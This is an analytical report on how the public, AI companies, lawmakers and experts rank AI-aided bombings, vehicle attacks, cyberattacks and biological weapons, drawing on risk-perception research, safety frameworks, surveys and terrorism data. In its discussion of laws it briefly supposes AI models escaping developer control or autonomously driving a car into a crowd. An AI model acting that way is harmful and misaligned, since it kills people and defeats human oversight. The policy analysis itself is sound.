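Warnings about AI-enabled hacking and biological weapons were prominent news in 2026, and biological misuse would get almost no coverage if the news reported only attacks. Ortutay's Associated Press story covered both threats because Anthropic had made an announcement, though there had been no outbreak or victims. Warnings about hacking also made news in earlier years, as in a Wall Street Journal headline that Shen cites: "Hackers With AI Are Harder to Stop, Microsoft Says."

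An announcement, a report or an official test, such as the US Government Accountability Office's test of chatbots, has a date and a source that a reporter can quote. Stories about them are common. Zhang and colleagues had people label 2,000 randomly chosen articles about AI, of which 407 discussed its risks in general terms and 193 described a specific incident. Studies that count only incidents therefore miss about two-thirds of the news about AI risk, including most warnings about biological weapons.

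The 2026 coverage casts doubt on the claim that quiet threats go unreported. The *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* report, which draws partly on records of public incidents, counts misuse and crime among the three most pressing areas of real-world concern. In that area it mentions fraud, cyberattacks and access to dangerous knowledge, but has no separate entry for bombings or vehicle attacks. Nobody appears to have published a count of the year's news by threat, so it is uncertain whether biological warnings received more or less space than AI-aided bombings.

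Journalists report on bombings when attackers carry them out, but they report on biological misuse mostly when companies, officials and researchers decide to issue warnings. If these groups issued fewer warnings next year, pathogens would fade from the news even if the danger had grown.

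## Why do some threats draw more concern than others?

People may worry about a threat because they think it is likely, because it horrifies them, or because the institutions they listen to keep bringing it up. Researchers have studied all three reasons since the 1970s, mostly for hazards such as tornadoes, nuclear power and tainted water. Applied to AI misuse, their work predicts strong concern about bombs but at least as much about biological weapons. Hacking is a better, though imperfect, example of a threat that draws little concern.

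### Quiet killers

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) is an important source of the idea that people overlook undramatic dangers. The researchers suspected that people judge how common a danger is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut known as the availability heuristic. If so, people should overestimate deaths from murders and tornadoes, which make the news, and underestimate deaths from "quiet killers" such as diabetes.

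In one study, researchers made 106 pairs from a list of 41 causes of death. They asked 111 college students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a random American, and by what factor. Strokes killed 85 percent more people than all accidents combined, yet fewer than a quarter of each group chose stroke. The students' average answer was that accidental death was 25 times as likely as death from stroke. The students also judged tornadoes a more likely cause of death than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many people.

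In a later experiment, students estimated the number of deaths per year directly. The table shows some results for a group told, as a guide, that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year. The estimates are geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme guesses.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Students' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
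| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

Lichtenstein and colleagues found two biases in answers like these. First, people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, so their estimates covered a much narrower range than the real numbers. Second, among causes that killed similar numbers of people, they tended to give higher estimates for the dramatic ones. For example, the students underestimated homicide deaths by a factor of about two, but diabetes deaths by a factor of 18.

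The researchers suspected that news coverage contributed to the bias. Over 184 days, the local newspaper reported 9.6 times as many deaths from homicide as from suicide, although suicide killed more people. Explaining the likely causes of earlier errors didn't help students correct them. Of the new answers from students who got the explanation, 54 percent were improvements, compared with 52 percent among students who didn't. The researchers also suspected that such biases might be even stronger for hazards without good statistics, such as research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources). AI-aided biological weapons also lack good statistics.

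But the best-known finding from this work, that people overestimate dramatic causes of death, has not held up well. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalyzed the original American data along with two later datasets, from Germany and Switzerland, on news coverage and public estimates. The media overrepresented dramatic causes of death in all three datasets, but the public overestimated them only in the American one. The combined data were five to seven times as probable if drama made no difference to people's errors as if it did.

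The number of cases people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates. Pachur concludes that people may discount what they see in the news when they judge how common something is. The analysis compared how the causes ranked, so it could miss errors in the size of people's estimates that didn't change the ranking. The list of causes also included homicide but not terrorism. Even so, the finding weakens the simple explanation that people overestimate how common bombings are because newspapers cover them too much.

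The two versions of the theory make different predictions about AI misuse. If people rely on memorable news, bombings and vehicle attacks should seem common. If they rely on the experiences of people they know, online fraud and hacked accounts should seem much more common, since many people know a victim of online crime and hardly anyone knows a victim of a bombing. The polls in which fraud ranks near the top of AI worries fit the second version better. Neither version applies well to biological misuse, because there are almost no cases to remember, although COVID-19 gave people a vivid idea of an epidemic.

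### Dread and the unknown

People can also fear something they know to be rare. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviewed studies in which people rated hazards on qualities such as how new and how controllable they were. Many of these ratings were correlated, so two dimensions could summarize most of them. The first, dread, combined lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The second, unknown risk, was high for hazards that were new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science.

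Dread mattered more. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. In the standard example, students and League of Women Voters members ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Experts' judgments followed estimates of yearly deaths much more closely than the other groups' did.

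A biological weapon should score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. It could kill huge numbers of people, and its victims could do little to protect themselves and might not know they had been exposed until they fell ill. An engineered pathogen would also be new, and scientists might not understand it at first. Slovic's research therefore gives a strong reason to doubt that people overlook biological weapons because they are undramatic. A bombing should score high on dread but low on unfamiliarity, because everyone understands what a bomb does. Ordinary hacking should score low on dread, because most victims lose only money or data.

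No published study appears to have rated these AI-aided attacks on Slovic's scales, so these placements are inferences. The closest measurements are Slovic's ratings of technologies and accidents, in which DNA technology scored high on unknown risk while dynamite and car accidents scored low. GovAI's 2019 survey only partly fits the dread account. Americans expected worse effects from weapons of mass destruction than from terrorist attacks, but they also expected worse effects from cyberattacks than from terrorist attacks. Hacking that shuts down hospitals or water supplies could inspire as much dread as a bomb, and people who heard "large-scale cyberattacks" may have pictured a failing power grid.

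Labels such as "synthetic biology" and "biosecurity," which drew little concern in the surveys, may not make people think of an attack. The public may therefore neglect biological misuse because they have never pictured an AI system helping to make a pathogen, and may fear it greatly once they do.

### When the odds stop mattering

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that people with strong emotions about a bad outcome focus on the outcome and pay little attention to how likely it is. Unlike availability, which leads people to misjudge the odds of a bombing, probability neglect can leave people just as afraid even when they know the odds.

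The clearest evidence came from an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical study that carried some chance of a bad outcome. When the outcome was a $20 penalty, the median answer was $1 for a 1 percent chance and $18 for a 99 percent chance. When it was a painful but harmless electric shock, the median rose by less than half, from $7 for a 1 percent chance to $10 for a 99 percent chance.

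Sunstein ran a similar test with 83 law students, who said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was 1 in 1,000,000 for some and 1 in 100,000 for others, and half of the groups read a gruesome description of the cancer. The tenfold higher risk raised the average payment from $71 to $194 with the plain description and from $133 to $241 with the gruesome one. The proportionally smaller increase with the gruesome description fits the theory, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) later wrote in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that payments for the vividly described cancer did not vary with the risk. This is true of the medians in the 2002 data, which were both $100, but not of the averages.

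Even without strong emotion, people respond weakly to differences between small probabilities. In one study that Sunstein cites, people offered the same average premium to insure against a risk of 1 in 100,000 as against one of 1 in 10,000,000. Each person saw only one of the risks, and few people can judge such numbers in isolation. Fear adds to this problem. Another study found that people would pay more for flight insurance against "terrorism" than for insurance against all causes, which would also cover terrorism.

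Distance from an attack also matters. For *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (2003), Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues asked 973 Americans in November 2001 to judge the chances of several terror-related events and several routine risks over the next year. Their answers about terror, but not about routine risks, depended on whether they lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center. Fear from the recent attack could explain this, as could a sensible belief that terrorists were more likely to strike New York again than a small town in Nebraska.

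Probability neglect predicts excessive fear of both bombs and pathogens, because both produce horrifying images. A person could be as frightened by a 1-in-10,000 chance of an engineered epidemic as by a 1-in-100 chance. Probability neglect predicts much less excessive fear of hacking, because the usual loss is more like the $20 penalty than the electric shock.

The same weakness can also produce too little fear. Sunstein describes evidence that people sort small risks into "safe" and "unsafe." In one study, 90 percent of participants said they wouldn't wear seat belts after hearing that the chance of dying in a crash was 0.00000025 per car trip, though that chance adds up over tens of thousands of trips. People could put biological misuse in either category. Those who have never heard a credible warning may treat the risk as zero, while others may think about little except the death toll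 after hearing one.

### How institutions make a risk bigger or smaller

Most people will never experience a bombing or a biological attack, so they learn about these threats from others. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, compared this process to a stereo receiver that strengthens some signals and weakens others. Scientists, government agencies, journalists, activists and friends all act as "stations" that select part of the information, interpret it and pass it on. The signal about a risk is more likely to grow stronger if there is a lot of information about it, if experts argue about it in public, if reports dramatize it, or if it evokes a powerful symbol such as a mushroom cloud.

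Their main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The released radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident led to stricter rules, devastated the company that ran the plant and turned many people against nuclear power. Such effects can spread to people who had nothing to do with the original event. After Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than a quarter, regardless of who had made it, although French rivals had expected to benefit.

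Institutions can also make people underestimate a risk. Kasperson and colleagues give smoking, radon gas in homes and driving without a seat belt as examples of serious dangers that drew little public interest. Everyday cybercrime is probably another, since reporters learn little new from each additional ransomware case.

Experts can be the first to filter which threats receive attention. In 1984, the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide when the public was intensely worried about food and groundwater. The agency focused on exposure through those two routes, although it knew that leaded gasoline was also a significant source. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about contaminated food and water from the start, but not about contaminated air. The same could happen with AI. If testers examine what a model knows about pathogens but never what it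 knows about bombs, their reports will lead to warnings about pathogens but not bombs.

The most useful part of this account for AI misuse is signal value, meaning what an event suggests about the future. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand trains. A small accident in a recombinant DNA laboratory can cause great alarm, because it suggests that nobody fully understands or controls the danger. Bombs are familiar, like trains, but the report that the Las Vegas Cybertruck bomber had used ChatGPT made that explosion seem like the start of a new kind of threat. A truck attack whose driver had used a chatbot to look up parade times would have much less signal value, because the chatbot would hardly have mattered to the attack.

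Social amplification, which Kasperson and colleagues called a "fledgling conceptual framework," is hard to test because it can explain almost any outcome after the fact. Researchers can attribute a rise in concern to institutions amplifying the risk and a fall to institutions weakening it. The framework is more useful for deciding what to study, such as who issues warnings and which events they choose, than for predicting how worried people will be.

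### What the theories predict

The table applies these accounts to the threats. All of its entries are inferences from the theories, not measurements.

| Threat | Easy to recall? | Dread | Unfamiliarity | What would probably amplify concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | Yes, from news | High | Low | An attack, especially one with a new role for AI |
| Driving into a crowd | Yes, from news | High | Low | An attack |
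| Hijacked driverless car | No | High | High | Any confirmed case, even without deaths |
| Cyber misuse | Yes, from personal experience | Usually low | Moderate | A failure at a hospital or power grid |
| Biological misuse | Attacks no, epidemics yes | Very high | High | A warning, a failed plot or an alarming test result |

Bombings and biological weapons can both draw strong concern, bombings because people can remember many of them and biological weapons because they are more dreaded and less familiar. Of the three threats, only cyber misuse can usually be expected to draw little fear relative to its harm, and frequent personal experience of it makes people more afraid. The threats therefore don't divide simply into dramatic conventional attacks and two quiet threats. Public concern about biological misuse will probably also be unstable, because news about it depends on warnings.

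### Does one fear crowd out another?

People who complain that others worry about the wrong threats often assume that fear is limited, so that someone who worries more about bombs must worry less about something else. The best evidence on this question for AI comes from three online experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi at the University of Zurich, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. According to SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025), some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

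The catastrophic headlines made participants more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants still worried more about problems such as biased decisions and job losses than about human extinction.

The experiments did not compare bombings with hacking or pathogens, so they can't rule out that concern about one of these threats reduces concern about the others. Bombings and biological attacks resemble each other more than job loss resembles extinction, and a story about one terrorist weapon might just as easily raise fear of another. Participants also read only a few headlines, whereas a real attack can bring months of coverage. A closer test would show some people a report about an AI-aided bombing and others a neutral story, then ask both groups how concerned they are about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

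Institutions have limited time and money, even if fear has no fixed limit. Newspapers face a similar limit, and Kasperson and colleagues argue that repeated stories about one risk draw attention away from others. The Zurich results weaken the claim that public fear of bombs reduces fear of other threats, but they don't show whether institutions that respond to this fear neglect other work.

### Is public concern a mistake?

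Slovic and Kasperson both disagreed with treating differences between fear and expected harm mainly as errors, as this account has done so far. Kasperson and colleagues argue that multiplying probability by harm leaves out things people have good reason to care about: whether the victims accepted the risk, whether they could control it, whether it falls unfairly on some groups, and what an event reveals about the institutions in charge. A bombing death, for example, is a murder by someone who chose the victims, may have hoped to terrorize everyone else, and may inspire imitators. People can therefore think a murder is worse than a fatal fall from a ladder without miscalculating the harm.

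Fear also does real harm. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2003) argues that terrorists exploit the public's neglect of probability to cause fear far out of proportion to the likely harm. But he also counts that fear as a harm in itself, which causes further harm as it spreads, and argues that governments should reduce even unjustified fear when the benefits exceed the costs. A count of deaths would miss most of the damage from an attack that killed two people and kept a million away from trains for a month.

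But Sunstein doubts that different values explain most disagreements between experts and the public. He argues that often experts know the facts and other people don't, or strong emotion has made people insensitive to the odds. The payment experiments offer a way to tell values from errors. Someone who thinks a murder is three times as bad as an accidental death should pay about three times as much to prevent it, but should still pay roughly ten times as much to remove a small risk that is ten times as large as another. A special horror of murder can therefore explain why people pay more overall, but not why they pay almost the same to remove very different risks.

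This test works only when the probabilities are known. Sunstein accepts that planning for the worst case might be sensible when nobody can estimate how likely a danger is. That exception matters for biological misuse, where estimates of the chance of an attack rest mostly on judgment. It matters less for bombings and vehicle attacks, which have happened often enough for analysts to estimate their frequency from past cases.

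Concern about intent, consent and control still gives little reason to worry more about bombs than about biological weapons. People who release a pathogen also intend to kill, and their victims don't consent either. The victims would have even less control, because they could infect their own families before they felt sick. Intent and injustice can justify putting a bombing ahead of a traffic accident with the same death toll, and perhaps ahead of a theft of equal cost. But giving murders triple weight, whether by bomb or by pathogen, doesn't change how those two threats rank against each other.

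## Which threats do AI companies, governments and experts put first?

AI companies put biological and chemical weapons first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all single them out in their safety plans. Two of them also single out cyberattacks, but none singles out explosives, firearms or vehicles. Recent laws on advanced AI follow much the same order. Experts' priorities are harder to determine because the main surveys combine cyber and biological misuse, but conventional attacks don't rank first in any of them.

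### Where companies set thresholds

Each of these companies has published a framework for handling the most severe risks from its models. Each framework centers on capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which the company says it needs stronger safeguards. These safeguards require substantial work. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, a model that could help people make known biological weapons needs filters on its conversations, bounties for outsiders who find ways around those filters, and protection against theft of the model.

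The table compares that policy with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025.

| Does the framework set a threshold? | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes, two | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No | Yes | No |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
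| Explosives, firearms and vehicles | No | No | No |
| Other subjects | Misaligned AI, automated research | Manipulation, misaligned AI, automated AI research | AI that improves itself |

The companies' thresholds concern different attackers. Anthropic's lower threshold covers people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who are trying to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Its higher threshold covers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that is trying to make something new and at least as harmful as COVID-19. A model meets this higher threshold if it can replace one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. OpenAI's threshold, quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, covers novices with a relevant technical background and compares a model with the tools available in 2021.

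Google DeepMind uses almost the same measure as added harm. A model reaches the company's CBRN threshold when it gives people with low or medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale," compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026 the company added a lower level for CBRN attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. This level might cover a chemical attack that killed a few dozen people, but it would not cover a bombing that killed as many.

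The cyber thresholds already matter in practice. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, but it is still concerned about hacking and has reported blocking people who used its models for cyberattacks. It reserves its framework for the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems.

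Attacks with bombs, guns and vehicles fall under ordinary usage rules. Anthropic handles harms outside its framework through its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society, and Google DeepMind handles them through Google's general safety practices. A company can still train a model to refuse requests for bomb instructions and close the account of anyone who asks. But its framework doesn't require it to test how much a new model would help a bomber before releasing it.

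OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* suggests a reason for the omission. The company tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new," and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. AI help with a bombing is plausible, and the harm is instantaneous. But it probably wouldn't count as severe or net new, because one bomb kills far fewer people than an epidemic could, and printed bomb-making instructions were available long before chatbots existed.

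These criteria are reasonable for a plan about catastrophes, but they are a poor guide to expected harm. If severity means the harm from one event, it doesn't reflect how often such events happen. A hundred extra attacks that killed ten people each would cause a thousand deaths, although no single attack would look severe.

### What the laws cover

Governments have largely written the companies' priorities into law. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Because lawmakers drew on these frameworks, their agreement with the companies is weaker evidence that the priorities are right than independent agreement would be.

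California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve an AI model that gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight.

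A truck bomb that killed 100 people would fall outside this definition even if a chatbot had helped design it, because the weapon is not CBRN and a human committed the murders. A ransomware attack by a gang that used AI as an assistant would also fall outside it. But an attack in which an AI model, acting on its own, steered a driverless car into a crowd could qualify.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and covered CBRN weapons and crimes that a model commits on its own. The governor signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance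 Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the California and EU rules, covers the same four. None of these texts gives explosives or vehicle attacks a category of their own.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* can be used to check these priorities because it reports probability estimates from a wider group of experts. The experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. They answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

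For each risk in their own area, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, with each point representing a 1 percent chance of that level over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy.

On average, the experts gave "weapons and cyberattacks" a 21.0 percent chance of catastrophic harm (95 percent confidence interval: 15.1 to 27.5 percent) if companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" safeguards, the probability fell to 12 percent. The study did not specify those safeguards, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies. In a separate question, all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list of 24 risks. More of them chose weapons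 and cyberattacks than any other risk (26.8 percent).

Because the category combines cyberattacks with CBRN weapons and explosives, its score doesn't show how the experts would rank them. If the experts saw a 20 percent chance of a catastrophic cyberattack and a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe from everything else in the category, the total would be about 21 percent. It would be the same if the 20 percent were for an engineered epidemic instead. The study acknowledges that the category runs from national weapons programs to lone individuals with ordinary AI tools.

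Explosives probably contribute little to the 21 percent, because a catastrophe is defined by thresholds of a million deaths or $100 billion in costs, which a truck bomb could hardly reach. Someone who thought AI would add 500 bombing deaths a year could still leave bombs out when assigning points to "catastrophic."

The scale may also inflate ratings for cyberattacks relative to pathogens. Righetti uses a value of roughly $8 million per life, which makes a million deaths about 80 times as bad as a $100 billion loss. An expert who judged pathogens by deaths and hacking by money would have needed much less harm to give hacking the same rating.

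The experts' probability estimates are probably too high in absolute terms. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Many had a professional stake in the risks they rated, and some had volunteered for the study. According to the study, such experts may be less well calibrated than forecasters with a track record.

### Forecasters and national security officials

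The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel how likely it was that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage. The panel answered between May 19 and June 10, 2026, and included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists whose past forecasts scored well for accuracy.

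| Group | Chance of such an event by the end of 2050 |
|---|---|
| AI experts (median) | 62% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 70% |
| General public | 35% |

The public thought such an event much less likely than the other two groups did, which doesn't fit the idea that ordinary people exaggerate dramatic dangers more than specialists do.

The experts and superforecasters also said that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians, a rough method, gives a chance of about 16 percent for experts and 18 percent for superforecasters. The Delphi panel gave 21 percent by 2030 to weapons and cyberattacks alone, with the same financial threshold but a minimum of a million deaths instead of 50. The Delphi definition also included damage to democracy and privacy, which may explain part of the difference. It is still odd for one category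 of catastrophe to look more likely than a much milder event of any kind, so the Delphi study's probabilities deserve less trust than its ranking of the risks.

When asked what would cause a major harm event, forecasters most often named cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Deliberate human weaponization of AI was in a lower tier, along with transport accidents. These forecasts are better evidence about conventional attacks than the Delphi study, because a large bombing or vehicle attack can easily kill 50 people. Forecasters could therefore have named such attacks as the most likely cause, but most did not.

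But "weaponization" could mean a bomb or a pathogen, so we can't use this result to rank the two. A bombing by someone who had only consulted a chatbot might not count as "AI-driven". The question also covered only the likelihood of crossing a threshold, so an epidemic that killed ten million people would count the same as a power failure that killed 60.

National security officials' answers are just as hard to break down by threat. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American practitioners, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, between April 30 and July 15. Eighty-seven percent were serving or had served in the US government. When ranking the top three threats that AI poses to national security, 72 percent included "adversarial misuse," compared with 51 percent for automated disinformation.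 The survey's example of adversarial misuse was biological or cyber weapons, which combined those two threats and omitted bombs.

Respondents could also answer extra questions in their own field. Of the 42 who took the cybersecurity section, 57 percent expected AI to favor attackers over defenders. Of the 25 who took the section on chemical and biological weapons, 52 percent (13 people) expected the same for those weapons. The five-point gap means very little because the groups were small and each judged only its own subject.

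Comparisons within the smaller group are more useful. Sixty-four percent were very or extremely concerned that AI would make it easier to misuse biological research, but only 41 percent felt that way about chemistry. Seventy percent thought AI was already raising the risk of biological weapons or would do so within two to three years. They disagreed about what this means in practice, and some insisted that producing and spreading a pathogen is harder than designing one.

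The institute recruited respondents through its own professional networks, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. The choice of subjects is also informative, because the survey had a third specialist section, on nuclear weapons, but none on explosives or conventional terrorism.

### Are conventional attacks the neglected threat?

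In Breaking Defense, Brobst argues that conventional attacks are neglected despite being common. He writes that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, while terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons have been rare and none with radiological or nuclear weapons has yet occurred. He points out that AI companies have been rapidly hiring CBRN specialists, mention CBRN threats repeatedly in their risk reports and fund outside groups that work on them. He sees no comparable effort on conventional weapons. He gives no figures for staff or spending, but the companies' frameworks support his claim.

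Brobst compares attacks of the same general kind to show how much AI could add. The Boston Marathon bombing killed five people and the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. A mass shooting in San Bernardino killed 14, while the Islamic State attacks in Paris killed 130. He attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with. The Boston bombers followed instructions in an al-Qaeda magazine, whereas the Oklahoma City bombers drew on military training and weapons manuals.

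These comparisons are weaker than they look because access to information can't alone explain why some attacks kill more people than others. The Oklahoma City bombers planned their attack in the mid-1990s, when few homes had internet access, and killed far more people than the Boston bombers did in 2013, when far more information was within reach. Military training may matter more than anything a person can read. The Paris attackers belonged to an organization that supplied trained people, weapons and money, and although a chatbot could help such a group plan, it couldn't provide the accomplices.

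Brobst asks AI companies to do three things:

- treat conventional threats as about equal in importance to CBRN threats, and hire specialists in them
- help police and intelligence agencies find suspicious accounts, even when the users haven't broken the company's rules
- make models more reluctant to translate weapons manuals or design replacement parts

Brobst's third request follows most directly from his evidence, because it addresses a specific kind of help. The second would expose many innocent users, including novelists, historians and soldiers, to police attention. The first doesn't follow from the claim that conventional attacks are more likely. Brobst is right that companies should consider probability as well as magnitude, but justifying equal priority would require an estimate of how many deaths AI adds in each category, and he doesn't offer one.

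In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) welcome the work on pandemics but think the field has focused on one attacker, the "lone wolf virus terrorist," and neglected states, terrorist groups and other weapons. They say this attacker came to officials' attention in 2023, when Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, brought a sealed container of test tubes to a briefing next to the White House. The tubes held ingredients for a pathogen that a chatbot had told him how to make.

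Hersman and Nelson's main technical argument is that a test of one threat can't replace a test of another. Explosives, nerve agents and contagious viruses each take different skills to make, so a model that can't help with a virus might still help with a bomb. Yet some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic without saying whether the same models could help with chemical or improvised explosive attacks. They also warn that someone who asks about an explosive attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, so a company that ignores the question could miss an early warning.

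The frameworks support part of this criticism. OpenAI's threshold does concern novices, and no company has a threshold for explosives. But the companies also consider attackers other than the lone virus-maker. Anthropic's higher threshold describes a well-funded team, and the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026) shows that in March 2025 it added a threshold for help to state programs with moderate resources. All three companies also name chemical weapons alongside biological ones. The complaint about attackers is therefore partly out of date, but the complaint about tests could still be right, because a company can name a weapon in a threshold without testing for it thoroughly.

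In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni argues that Hersman and Nelson still take the danger from AI too seriously. He grants that an unrestricted AI model could help someone handle and grow a pathogen, but he considers obtaining the right strain and spreading it effectively the big obstacles. He also questions who would want to attempt such an attack. He argues that states with biological weapons programs can use agents they already understand, and that an angry loner would more likely buy a rifle. He challenges anyone to name a terrorist group with such plans.

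His account of the obstacles is a good reason to keep the estimated probability low, but a weaker reason to ignore the danger. Most attackers would choose the rifle, but the tail risk comes from the few who would not, and Brobst's own examples include Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Nobody can name such a group today, but one could still form. Mauroni also thinks the US government should worry more about natural pandemics, which he considers much more probable. That is a fair point about public budgets, but an AI company may be able to prevent some misuse by changing how its chatbot answers questions, and it can't prevent a natural outbreak that way.

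Rifle attacks are also a problem for Brobst's argument. If an attacker can kill many people with a weapon that takes little technical skill, AI adds little to the attack, however common such attacks are. The same is true of driving into a crowd. Brobst's case is strongest for large bombs, captured military weapons and coordinated assaults, where a lack of skill or planning often stops people who already want to kill.

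## How much harm does AI add to attacks with explosives and vehicles?

AI has probably added few deaths to bombings and vehicle attacks so far. Attackers and would-be attackers have used chatbots in dozens of known cases, but that doesn't show they needed them. AI's effect is most uncertain for armed groups in countries such as Nigeria, where terrorism kills far more people than in the West and outsiders have trouble checking what AI contributed.

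### How many people terrorism kills

Terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2,944 attacks in 2025, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026). That was 28 percent fewer deaths than in 2024 and about half the 2015 peak. Almost 70 percent of the deaths were in Pakistan, Burkina Faso, Nigeria, Niger and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Only about 1 percent were in countries without an armed conflict.

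Terrorist attacks killed 57 people in Western countries, up from 15 the year before. Cook (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*, that the European Union had 45 attacks, that about half of them failed or were stopped by police, and that they killed six people.

Bombs probably account for a minority of terrorism deaths worldwide. Bombings made up almost 16 percent of attacks by Islamic State, the deadliest group, while armed assaults made up 78 percent. Armed assaults also made up 76 percent of attacks by JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel and the second-deadliest group. The year's 20 deadliest attacks killed about 1,280 people, and the index describes only one of those attacks as involving a bomb. In that attack, al-Shabaab set off a car bomb in a Somali town before its fighters stormed the town, and the group claimed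 to have killed 63 soldiers. These figures give only a rough idea of how many deaths bombs cause worldwide, because bombs' share of attacks can differ from their share of deaths.

Vehicle attacks matter much more in the West than elsewhere. The truck attack in New Orleans on January 1, 2025, killed 14 people, half of that year's terrorism deaths in the United States and a quarter of those in the West. One attack can make up a large share of a year's deaths, so if AI added five deaths a year in Western countries, nobody could detect the increase in annual totals that jump from 15 to 57.

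### Recorded cases of AI use

The October 2026 analysis by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) covers twelve violent plots in which people used AI chatbots. It focuses on Europe and North America and on help with preparing attacks, and it excludes the much more common use of AI for propaganda. ICCT had identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI in those regions since the start of 2025, and it judges that AI is quickly becoming a key feature of terrorist activity.

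All twelve plotters used AI, so the sample can't show how common AI use is among plotters or whether it helps them succeed. That would require a comparison with similar plots by people who didn't use AI. The sample also leaves out the countries where most victims of terrorism die.

A month earlier, the same center published *In Their Eyes* (2026), a broader review by Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues of 41 official reports by security services in 23 EU countries. It found that the overall terrorist threat was persistent rather than fundamentally transformed. This finding is compatible with a rise in AI use, because a plotter can switch from a search engine to a chatbot without becoming more dangerous. However, most of the reports date from 2025, so they would miss a more recent change.

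Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, keeps a longer list of more than 30 public cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026). The list includes other mass violence as well as terrorism, so its deaths aren't simply a subset of the 5,582 in the terrorism index.

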